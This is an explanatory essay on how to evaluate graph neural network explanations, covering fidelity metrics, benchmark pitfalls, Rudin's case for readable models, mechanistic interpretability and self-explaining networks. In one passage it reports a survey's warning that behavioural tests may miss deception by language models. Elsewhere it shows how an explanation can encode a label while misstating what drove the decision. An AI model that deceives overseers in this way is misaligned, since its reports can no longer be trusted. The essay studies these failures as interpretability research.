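Some versions count changes of label instead of changes in probability. Yuan and colleagues note that the probability version is more sensitive, since a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 doesn't change the label "fraud". Versions also differ in whether they use the predicted label or the true one. Zhu and colleagues use the true label, which can penalize a good explanation when the network is wrong. If the network flags an innocent customer, deleting the evidence that caused the error restores the correct label, so their formula gives the explanation the customer needs a Fid+ of −1, the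 worst possible value.

Even the names of the scores are confusing. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fid+ both as the effect of removing the important part of the graph and as a measure of how well that part preserves the prediction. Anyone comparing published scores should check which part the researchers deleted.

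The whole graph gets the best possible result on both tests, so scores are comparable only between explanations of similar size. They also need to be compared with a random baseline. A Fid+ of 0.60 is impressive if deleting four random payments changes nothing, but not if it lowers the output just as much. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) therefore includes random selection among the nine methods it compares on nine real datasets.

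### Graphs the network has never seen

Both tests run the network on graphs unlike those it was trained on. In the MUTAG molecules, the NO₂ group that researchers often treat as the true explanation has two edges, while the average molecule has about 20. If the Fid− test keeps only that group, the network runs on a fragment about a tenth of the usual size.

The result also depends on whether the researcher deletes an edge or only weakens it, and whether he sets a feature to zero or replaces it with a random value. A bank could choose the milder alteration to make its explanations look good without misreporting any numbers. *Zorro* distinguishes validity, which requires the explanation alone to produce the same prediction, from stability, which requires the prediction to survive random changes to everything outside the explanation. An explanation can do well on validity and badly on stability.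 Because common metrics can miss explanations known to be unfaithful, the Extension Sufficiency Test is stricter and tries many ways of adding the rest of the graph back.

One remedy is to train the network on the altered graphs too, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the parts of each graph that the explanation marks as important, then fine-tunes the network (trains it a little further). If the network can still predict the labels, the removed parts were not essential to the task. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network being tested is no longer the one that made the decision. The fine-tuned network may also learn to use evidence that the original did not use. And people outside the company that owns the network usually can't retrain it.

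### Robust fidelity

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu Zheng, Farhad Shirani and colleagues leave the network unchanged and make smaller changes to the graph. For their version of Fid+, they delete each edge of the explanation with a small probability $\alpha_1$. For Fid−, they keep the whole explanation and each of the other edges with a high probability $\alpha_2$. They then average the drop in output over many random samples. Their experiments used 50 samples, with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. With these settings, a 20-edge molecule with a two-edge explanation keeps about 18 edges on average in the new Fid− test, compared with two in the old one.

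Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the original scores. Setting them to 0 and 1 leaves every graph intact, so the scores are always zero and useless. The method is a compromise between these extremes.

To test Fid+, Zheng and colleagues used three artificial datasets and MUTAG, all with a known pattern behind each label. They altered the correct explanation by known amounts, deleting up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the edges outside it. A good Fid+ should fall steadily as the explanation moves away from the correct one, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −1. They tested a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' numbers and passes the sum through a small neural network.

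| Dataset | GCN, original Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, original Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The original Fid+ was close to useless on several of these tasks, while the robust version ranked the explanations almost perfectly on seven of the eight. Zheng and colleagues also proved that the difference between the original scores, Fid+ minus Fid−, ranks explanations correctly in an idealised case where the network checks for one fixed pattern and gives the right answer for every possible graph. Real networks don't behave this way on unusual graphs.

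Some evidence also supports the older approach. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* compared methods on three datasets with known patterns and found that scores for necessity and sufficiency ranked the methods in much the same order as checking them against the known patterns did. One of the datasets was Tree-Cycles, on which the original Fid+ did so badly in the later test. The two results may be compatible, since telling a good method from a poor one is easier than ordering many damaged copies of the same explanation.

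Robust fidelity still gives the whole graph a perfect score, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires choosing $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and the resulting numbers are harder to interpret. With a two-edge explanation and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, 81% of random deletions remove neither edge. If losing either edge lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.30, the robust Fid+ is only 0.19 × 0.60, or about 0.11. This number can still be used to rank explanations, but a doctor can no longer read from it how much of the model's output depends on the evidence she has been shown.

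The remaining failure occurred with the GIN on Tree-Grid, where both versions of Fid+ gave better scores to worse explanations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GINs generalise poorly on this task. If so, the network may not have been using the grid pattern, in which case distance from that pattern was the wrong measure of an explanation's quality.

### When the expected answer is wrong

That possibility affects every comparison with a planted pattern. In most of these tests, the method ranks the edges and the researcher calculates the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the pattern ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues use a related measure, graph explanation accuracy, which later papers such as *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) also use. Both measures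 compare the explanation with the rule the researcher had in mind when labelling the graphs.

Lukas Faber and colleagues objected to comparing explanations with ground truth in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), because a method that correctly reports an unexpected rule scores poorly. In a hospital dataset, for example, every patient with a certain infection might also have received the same antibiotic, and a network might predict the infection from the prescription alone. The test would fail an explainer that correctly highlights the prescription and pass one that highlights the symptoms.

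High accuracy does not rule this out, because both rules are equally accurate on such data. It does help somewhat, since Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to rely more on the evidence that determines the label.

Himmelhuber proposes to find the correct explanation separately for each network by searching for the smallest pattern on which its prediction is most certain. In the house test, that pattern might be the triangle instead of the whole house. But the search runs the network on isolated fragments, so the problem of unfamiliar graphs returns. It also favours GNNExplainer, whose objective is nearly the same.

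A planted pattern is still useful if the researcher can show that the network depends on it. The researcher can build a network by hand to follow a known rule, though results on such a network may not carry over to trained ones. Another option is to make the alternatives uninformative, for example by giving the antibiotic to infected and healthy patients equally often. Without such a check, a low score could mean either that the explainer failed or that the network follows an unexpected rule.

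### What the comparative studies found

Amara and colleagues compared methods for explaining node labels on artificial graphs, ten real datasets and the eBay transactions. No method was best on every measure. Gradient methods did best on graphs with complex structure. Personalised PageRank did best on the artificial graphs. It ranks the other nodes by how often a walker would visit them while following random links and regularly jumping back to the node being explained.

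Personalised PageRank doesn't use the network it is supposed to explain, so it would give the same answer for a fraud detector, a broken fraud detector and a network with random weights. Its success shows that a method can score well on the artificial tests by finding well-connected nodes nearby, which is where the planted patterns usually are. This weakens much of the early evidence for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, since both became known for their results on graphs of this kind.

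Zhu and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on three kinds of network, using four scientific datasets rather than simple planted patterns. Two datasets came from particle physics and two from biochemistry. Each input was a set of points in space, such as the atoms of a molecule, which the researchers could treat as a graph by linking nearby points. They knew which points were responsible for the label from scientific knowledge or a reliable simulation. They could therefore test separately whether a method found what the network was sensitive to and whether it found what decided the label.

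Post-hoc methods generally did well on the first question and poorly on the second. A faithful explanation of an imperfect model should behave this way, so the result supports using these methods to audit a network more than to make discoveries. But Zhu and colleagues measured sensitivity with fidelity scores, which have the weaknesses already described. Some methods were also inconsistent across datasets. On one of the physics datasets, SubgraphX needed more than 72 hours on a modern graphics processor to explain a single trained network, so the researchers tested it on only two of the four datasets.

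The newest comparison, by Chen and colleagues, covers ten datasets of labelled graphs and two kinds of network. It introduces SeeExplainer, which groups neighbouring nodes into clusters before testing their importance. SeeExplainer came first in all 20 combinations of dataset and network. On MUTAG with a GIN, its Fid+ minus Fid− was 64.2 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for PGExplainer and 1.1 for GNNExplainer. The order of the older methods changed from dataset to dataset. GraphLIME, which fits a simpler model around each prediction, scored 41.3 on MUTAG and −5.0 on NCI1, a set of molecules tested against cancer cells.

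These results probably make SeeExplainer look better than it is, because it decides what to include by deleting each cluster or link and measuring the drop in output. That drop is nearly the same quantity that Fid+ measures, whereas GNNExplainer optimises a different one. Chen and colleagues also trained each network 20 times and explained only the most accurate version, so one cannot tell from their figures whether the explanations would have been the same for the other 19.

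### Explaining the same thing again

A simple way to test an explanation without knowing the correct one is to repeat it with a new seed, the number that determines the random starting values. Training usually starts from random weights, and methods such as GNNExplainer also start from random mask values. If a new seed changes the explanation but not the predictions, a single run is a poor basis for a medical decision.

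Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, ran this test on GNNExplainer. They generated two kinds of random graph, with 300 nodes in each graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs link nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, which creates a few large hubs. Every node had four features: its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links, how densely its neighbours link to one another, and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a group whose members each have at least $k$ links within the group.

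Three kinds of GNN, with one to four layers, all classified the graphs with 100% accuracy. But the feature importances from GNNExplainer changed with the kind of GNN, the number of layers, the length of the nodes' lists of numbers and the random seed. Only the density of links among neighbours had consistently low importance. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call the changes between seeds quite extreme in some cases. They found similar instability on randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports, although the GNNs again classified every graph correctly.

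They also object that the number of links should have been the most important feature, since it is the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph, yet GNNExplainer often ranked the neighbours' average or the core number as high or higher. This is weaker evidence against the method. If every new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three links, as their settings suggest, no node can have a core number above 3, while many nodes reach 4 in an Erdős–Rényi graph with equally many links. A network could therefore separate the graphs by core number alone, and GNNExplainer would then be right to rank it above the number of links.

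The variation between seeds is harder to dismiss, but it has two possible causes. Two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features, in which case different explanations are correct. Alternatively, GNNExplainer may have produced a different mask each time. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that their results do not separate these causes. An auditor can separate them by rerunning only the explainer on the same trained network. If the explanation still changes, either the explainer is unreliable or the graph contains several sufficient explanations. Fid− can help to decide which, because different explanations that each preserve the output suggest that the graph contains redundant evidence.

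Zhu and colleagues likewise found that post-hoc explanations varied greatly between accurate networks trained in the same way from ten different seeds. Combining the explanations from several networks brought them much closer to the evidence that determines the label, which helps a biologist looking for a binding site. A patient's risk score, however, comes from one network, and an explanation averaged over several may not match what any one of them did.

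The length of training also matters. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask, which also learns to mask edges, with ten seeds each for the network and the explainer. The networks were about 100% accurate on the artificial BA-2motifs graphs and about 90% on MUTAG, but the explanations' agreement with the known patterns still varied widely between seeds.

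On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations within the first five to ten passes through the training data. With further training, they got better at their objective, preserving the network's output, but their explanations became much worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A masked graph is an unfamiliar input to the network, and a flexible explainer can find fragments that happen to produce the right label without being the reason for it. Miao and colleagues were promoting GSAT, a self-explaining network, as the alternative, and they graded the explanations against expected patterns that the networks may not have used. But even if the later explanations described the networks better, users could not tell from the explainer's training objective when to stop training, and on real data they would have no known pattern to check against.

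Small changes to the input can also alter an explanation, even when the prediction stays the same. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "stability" to mean resistance to such changes, whereas Chen and colleagues use it to mean how little the fidelity score varies as the explanation's size changes. SeeExplainer had near-perfect stability in their tests because it is designed to return the same subgraph whatever size the user requests. A hospital that buys an explainer advertised as stable would still need to ask whether a second run gives the same explanation.

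## Why do some researchers reject explanation after the fact, and what do others reply?

Some researchers think post-hoc explanation is the wrong approach for serious decisions, and that better tests would not fix this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should replace opaque models with readable ones. Researchers who favour internal inspection would keep the opaque model but work out how it computes its output. Defenders of post-hoc methods have replied to both, and some writers on medicine doubt that doctors need an explanation at all.

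### Rudin's case for readable models

By an explanation, Rudin means a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument has three premises:

1. A simplified account of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, the institution could use the account and discard the black box.
2. On structured data with meaningful features, a readable model often predicts about as well as a complex one.
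3. In high-stakes decisions, building a readable model costs less than living with a flawed or needlessly complicated one.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases. It is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are cannot fully trust the explanation in any single case. The written rules that Armgaan and colleagues extracted from GNNs have this problem too.

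The premise is less convincing for explanations that do not try to copy the whole model. For example, the statement that deleting two payments lifts a fraud flag can be exactly true, however complicated the network is. Rudin objects that many such results leave out too much, and she suggests calling them summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

A simple model can also match a black box's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend instead on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The same mistake is easy to make with graphs. People often trade with others who live nearby, so a simple model could imitate a fraud detector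 by using customers' postcodes even if the detector has no access to them.

### Is a readable model accurate enough?

Rudin's main evidence on accuracy also comes from the courts. An algorithm called CORELS searches for a short list of if-then rules, $f$, that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard to solve in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on data from Broward County, Florida. The resulting list has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than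 three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

This list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison does not show that three rules can match a neural network. Rudin's other evidence is more relevant. She reports that standard machine learning methods and readable ones predict repeat offending about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

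In these examples, each case has features that are meaningful in themselves. In a graph, some of the evidence is in the links, so for GNNs the premise about accuracy is the one that most needs testing. A researcher can test it by training a GNN and a readable model on the same graph and comparing their errors on new cases. For a fair comparison, the readable model should be able to use features calculated from the graph, such as the number of known fraudsters a customer has paid. Rudin also objects to comparing a modern deep network with a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, and to freezing the data before anyone has learned from the first model.

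The answer may depend on the kind of graph. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage on images, although she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. A molecule may be more like an image than like a court record, because its properties depend on how its parts fit together. A few counts might capture most of what matters in a graph of payments.

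Complexity also makes mistakes in the data harder to find. If clerks enter 130 factors by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. At the same error rate, a GNN that uses one entry from each of 400 contacts would have at least one wrong input in about 98% of cases, though most of these errors would have little effect. A readable model that counts over the same contacts would use the same wrong entries, but an investigator could more easily see which ones had changed the result.

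Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of readable models on the same task. A regulator could then see how much accuracy a bank gains by using a GNN.

One objection is that people can game a model they understand. Rudin answers that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so raising one's credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. This answer works less well for fraud detection. A fraudster who learns that two suspicious payments trigger a flag can avoid it by sending the second through another account, without committing any less fraud.

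### Which input mattered, and what the network did with it

Rudin also argues that an explanation can correctly identify the important part of the input without revealing how the model used it. In her example, an image classifier's heat map of the evidence that a photograph of a dog shows a "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

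Suppose two banks use different networks to detect fraud. Network A flags customers who have paid at least two known fraudsters. Network B flags customers who have paid known fraudsters more than £1,000 in total. A customer has paid £600 to each of two known fraudsters, $a$ and $b$, and £50 to an honest shop, $c$. Both networks flag her, and both would stop flagging her if either $a$ or $b$ were removed from the graph.

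No method that only deletes edges can tell these networks apart on this case, because they give the same output for every combination of the three payments. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for both. The smallest set of payments that is enough for a flag is $a$ and $b$ together for both. Yet the networks disagree about the next two customers:

| Payments to known fraudsters | Network A | Network B |
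|---|---|---|
| £600 and £600 | Flag | Flag |
| £20 and £20 | Flag | No flag |
| £5,000, once | No flag | Flag |

An investigator could discover the difference without looking inside the networks by changing the amounts instead of deleting the payments. But she would have to think of doing that. A real network may use many features of every account within two or three steps, and nobody can test every combination.

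This is the main argument for internal inspection, which the literature usually calls mechanistic interpretability. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) associate explaining a system's outputs with the question "why?" and understanding its internal workings with "how?". They compare internal inspection to reverse-engineering a computer program. In the example, an inspector would look for a number inside the network that tracks either the count of fraudsters or the total paid to them, then change that number to see whether the flag changed too.

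Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if people do not fully understand the system, and that tests of behaviour alone may miss deception. They are mainly concerned with large, increasingly autonomous systems such as language models. A fraud detector can cause the same difficulty without being deceptive, since Network A and Network B behave identically until a case arises on which they differ.

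### Replacing the network or taking it apart

Rudin and the supporters of internal inspection both want to know the rule behind a decision, but Rudin would have a bank build a model whose rule is readable from the start. Internal inspection begins with a finished network, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify it as a post-hoc approach.

Rudin's claim that a simplified account must be wrong somewhere also applies to inspecting a network's internals. For example, the description "the network adds up the payments" may cover most of the calculation but omit the small effects of thousands of other weights. A readable model avoids this problem because people can read the whole calculation and don't need a simplified account of it.

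A bank that switches to a readable model may lose accuracy, in which case it will wrongly freeze more customers' accounts. Inspecting the network instead leaves its accuracy unchanged, but the bank may spend months on the work and still not know what rule the network follows.

### The reply from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London replied to demands for explanation by pointing out that medicine often does without it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a network has been shown to work. Insisting on a readable model could harm patients if that model is less accurate.

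The comparison with drugs is weaker for networks whose input depends on local records. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a hospital's graph changes when the hospital buys new equipment or changes how it records diagnoses. Rudin cites a neural network for X-ray images that had picked up on the word "portable", which described the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Such a network can do well in one hospital and badly in another. London's supporters could answer that this is a reason to test the network in more hospitals, not to explain it.

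In a 2021 article on the "false hope" of current explainable AI in health care, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations for individual patients. Their remedy, however, is thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients and hospitals not included in its training data.

I find that validation answers a hospital's question better than a patient's.

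An error rate measured across a group cannot show a patient whether her score reflects her illness or a mistake in her records. Validation also depends on the test data, which can be poor even in a benchmark that a whole field relies on.

### Explanations as a way to find faults

Defenders of post-hoc methods can use explanations to find faults and suggest hypotheses, then check both by other means, without claiming that an explanation can justify an individual decision. Rudin herself says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the fault in the X-ray network.

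Andrea Mastropietro, Giuseppe Pasculli and Jürgen Bajorath tested this defence in a 2023 study. According to the University of Bonn's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), they examined six kinds of GNN that predict affinity, the strength with which a drug molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein. The graphs contained edges within the protein, within the ligand and between the two. A network that had learned how binding works should rely heavily on the edges between the protein and the ligand.

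The researchers ranked the edges with EdgeSHAPer, which estimates a Shapley value for each edge, and compared it with a different type of method. They looked at the 25 highest-ranked edges for each prediction. Most of the networks relied mainly on the ligand and had learned few of its interactions with the protein. The researchers concluded that the networks mostly reproduced affinities memorized from similar training molecules, whatever the target protein. However, two of the six networks used more of the interactions when the ligand bound more strongly.

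The rankings support only part of this conclusion. They are evidence that the ligand mattered more than its contacts with the protein, but they do not show whether the network relied on memory or had learned a general rule, for example that larger molecules bind more strongly. Distinguishing the two requires another test.

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, looked for memorisation without using an explanation method. They compared PDBbind, the usual training database for these models, with the usual test benchmark. For 49% of the test cases, the training data contained a very similar protein and ligand in a similar position, with a similar affinity. A simple program averaged the affinities of the five most similar ligands in the training data, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.707 with the measured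 values, which was competitive with some published neural networks.

They then removed the near-duplicates and other redundant cases to create a new training set, CleanSplit. The table gives the test errors for their GNN, GEMS, and for the simple program in pK units, where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength.

| Training data | GEMS | GEMS without the protein | Average of five similar ligands |
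|---|---|---|---|
| PDBbind | 1.223 | 1.424 | 1.539 |
| CleanSplit | 1.308 | 1.572 | 1.711 |

With the original data, GEMS could make competitive predictions without any information about the protein. This shows the shortcut was available. The 2023 study is evidence that networks used it even when they were also given information about the protein.

Graber and colleagues also argue that GEMS learns real interactions when trained on the cleaner data, because removing the protein makes its predictions much worse. The table gives only modest support for this, since removing the protein raises the error by 0.26 with CleanSplit and by 0.20 with the original data. The 144 test cases that never had near-duplicates are better evidence. On these, training on CleanSplit lowered the error from 1.483 to 1.367, even though the network had fewer examples to learn from.

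Neither result shows that GEMS uses the right part of the protein. Post-hoc methods can help check this. Zhu and colleagues, for example, counted how many of an explanation's 20 top-ranked points were in the protein's binding site.

The affinity studies support a modest version of the defence. The explanations raised a well-founded suspicion, but other tests had to confirm it, and those tests could have found the fault without any explanations. The case also counts against relying on validation alone. The benchmark made Pafnucy, an older neural network that does not use graphs, look much better than it was. Its error was 1.046 when Graber and colleagues trained it on the original data, and 1.484 when they trained it on CleanSplit.

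### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

The search for new antibiotics is a more favourable case. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises a study in which the team tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections, and whether they killed three types of human cell. The team trained GNNs on the results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds. They then selected for high activity, low toxicity, novelty and suitable chemistry, which left 3,646 compounds.

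For 380 of these, the team searched for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its predicted activity. The program repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and had the network score what was left. The team then tested compounds in the laboratory and focused on two that shared a rationale. Both worked against bacteria resistant to several drugs, including MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*. One also reduced MRSA infections in two mouse experiments.

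Here the explanation served as a hypothesis about which part of the molecule might define a new class of antibiotics. A wrong hypothesis would have wasted some laboratory work, but the experiments did not depend on the explanation being faithful. Oh and Jin accept this kind of use because the hypothesis is tested against independent evidence.

The explanations' contribution is harder to judge. The experiments show that the compounds work, but not that the rationales correctly describe the network. Chemists might also have noticed the shared structure by comparing the highest-scoring compounds themselves. Lynn Silver, an outside expert whose opinion accompanies the summary, says the system may well improve the odds of finding new classes compared with random screening. That comparison does not show whether the explanations add anything to the network's predictions.

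An earlier GNN from the same laboratory helped discover another antibiotic, halicin, without this kind of explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the move from such black boxes to explainable models a "pivotal maturation". It criticises the halicin work for lacking a mechanistic explanation, but the evidence it cites, the drug's low similarity to known antibiotics, shows only that halicin is chemically unusual.

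The newer models do not supply a mechanism either. Wong and Collins describe them as "mechanism agnostic", and further study of the compounds showed how they disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, halicin appears to work in a similar way. The rationale is still useful because it points to a class of related compounds, which gives chemists more to work with than a single hit.

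### Objections to internal inspection

Inspecting a model's internals is meant to show how it reaches a decision, which a rationale does not, but so far it has mostly produced partial findings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that most current research tackles only parts of the problem, such as finding where a network represents a particular feature. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, an inspector may find a neuron that responds to payments to fraudsters, then later find that it also responds to new accounts and foreign currencies.

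A partial understanding of a network can still be useful. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious research, which aims to understand a network completely, from pragmatic research, which aims at particular safety tasks. A bank that only wants to know whether its network counts payments or adds them up does not need to understand every neuron, but it still needs access to the weights and specialists who can interpret them. Most of the methods come from work on language and image models, and Barez and colleagues list applying them beyond transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as an open problem.

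A more serious objection is that inspection can lead to convincing but false conclusions. Suppose an inspector finds a value inside Network B that rises with the number of fraudsters a customer has paid. He might conclude that the network counts them. But customers who pay more fraudsters usually pay them more money in total, so the value may represent the total amount. Or the network may calculate a count that its later layers don't use. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

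Changing the number and watching the output gives stronger evidence than finding a correlation. But the network may never produce the altered value on real data, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs arises here too. An inspector can guard against this by testing whether his explanation of the network predicts new cases. For example, if he thinks that Network B counts fraudsters, the customer who made a single payment of £5,000 will prove him wrong.

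Even a correct description of how the network works may be of little use to the person affected. If a customer's account is frozen, learning that the network adds up payments to known fraudsters would help her challenge that rule, but she would need the list of payments to challenge the decision.

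## Do networks that output their own explanations report what they use?

A self-explaining fraud detector lists payments with each flag as part of its calculation. The usual argument for trusting the list is that the part of the network that makes the prediction receives nothing else. But the part that chooses the payments receives the whole graph, so it can compute the answer and encode it in a choice of payments that played no part in reaching that answer.

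### An extractor and a classifier

A self-explaining network consists of two GNNs, one after the other:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and selects a subgraph $R$. The classifier $g$ predicts the label from $R$ alone, and $R$ is also the explanation. In practice the extractor scores every node or edge between 0 and 1, then keeps either those above a threshold or a fixed share with the highest scores. Training adjusts both parts together, so the classifier learns from fragments of graphs, whereas a post-hoc method runs fragments through a finished network that was not trained on them.

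GSAT, by Miao and colleagues, is a popular network of this type. It first runs message passing over the whole graph. For each edge, a small neural network computes a probability $p$ from the embeddings of the two nodes that the edge connects. On every training pass, GSAT keeps each edge with probability $p$, and the classifier predicts from the remaining graph. The extractor, which computes the probabilities, shares all its layers with the classifier except the last ones.

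Without a further condition, the extractor could set every probability to 1 and pass on the whole graph. GSAT therefore limits how much information about the original graph can reach the classifier. For every edge, it adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

$$\lambda\,\big[\,p\,\ln(p/r) + (1-p)\,\ln\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big)\big]$$

The constant $r$ is a default probability (such as 0.7), $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. An edge with $p = r$ adds no penalty, because a probability shared by every edge of every graph carries no information. With $r = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 1$, raising an edge's probability to 1 adds 0.36 to the penalty. Training should do this only where randomly dropping the edge would increase the prediction loss by more than 0.36. The edges with probabilities close to 1 are the explanation.

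Miao and colleagues chose this limit over a cap on the number of edges because important patterns vary in size. The chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble, for example, range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms, and one molecule may contain several of them. On eight datasets, GSAT was up to 5% more accurate than the best earlier methods and matched the expected explanations up to 20% better, though this match measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

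### A green node that means "red"

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-explaining network can be perfectly accurate while producing degenerate explanations, which encode the predicted label but are unrelated to how the model reached it.

Their example is a set of graphs made up of red and blue nodes, and the task is to predict whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, with no links to anything. These two nodes are the same in every graph, so they cannot help with the task. Yet the following network always gives the right answer:

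- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node if there are more blue ones.
- The classifier outputs "not more blue" if it receives the green node and "more blue" if it receives the violet node. If it receives anything else, it gives both labels a probability of 50%.

The extractor determines the class, and the classifier only decodes its signal. A user who sees the green node highlighted in every graph with a red majority would conclude that green nodes matter.

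Suppose a graph has 3 red and 2 blue nodes. The network selects the green node and correctly outputs "not more blue". An auditor who suspects the explanation can delete parts of the graph and run the whole network again:

| Nodes left in the graph | Node selected | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | Green | Not more blue |
| Green only | Green | Not more blue |
| All except green | None | Uncertain |
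| Green, violet and the 2 blue nodes | Violet | More blue |

Keeping only the green node preserves the output, because the red and blue counts are both zero and so there are still at least as many red nodes as blue ones. The explanation therefore passes the test behind Fid−. It also passes the test behind Fid+, because deleting the green node makes the output uncertain. Only the last row shows that the explanation leaves out nodes the network uses, since the output flips when the red nodes are removed even though the green node is still there.

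Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests are unsuitable for finding such failures. The classifier depends on the explanation by design, so deleting the explanation changes the output even when its content is irrelevant.

### Why training can lead there

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution is optimal for five designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) under the whole training objective, including any penalty on the explanation. The proof requires, for each label, one irrelevant node that appears in every graph, and an extractor that clearly separates selected from unselected nodes.

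The penalty can be lower for the irrelevant node than for the relevant ones. Azzolin and colleagues applied GSAT's penalty to nodes and set $r$ to 0.3 for the colour task. Each selected node then adds $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.20, to the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. In the graph with 3 red and 2 blue nodes, an explanation needs two red nodes to guarantee that blue does not outnumber red, whatever else the graph contains, and these add 2.41. Both solutions predict perfectly, so the training objective is lower when the network selects the green node.

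Many real graphs contain something similar to the green node. In a graph of payments, every customer might have one edge to the bank's fee account and another to the tax office. A fraud detector could give the fee payment as its explanation for customers it flags and the tax payment for those it clears. A flagged customer would then be shown a real payment that played no part in the decision. Azzolin and colleagues extend the proof to irrelevant subgraphs that appear in only some of the graphs, as long as each is no larger than the explanation it replaces.

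The theorem shows that these solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also implies that two equally accurate networks can use the same signal in opposite ways, since swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier doesn't change any prediction.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table is an instance of a general test. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) always keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph and records the largest change in the output:

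$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $G'$ is any subgraph of the original graph $G$ that contains the explanation $R$, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. An explanation with an EST of zero is sufficient in a strong sense, because the output stays the same whichever parts of the rest of the graph are kept. EST uses the maximum difference because an average over many alterations that barely affect the output could hide a rare one that shows the explanation is insufficient.

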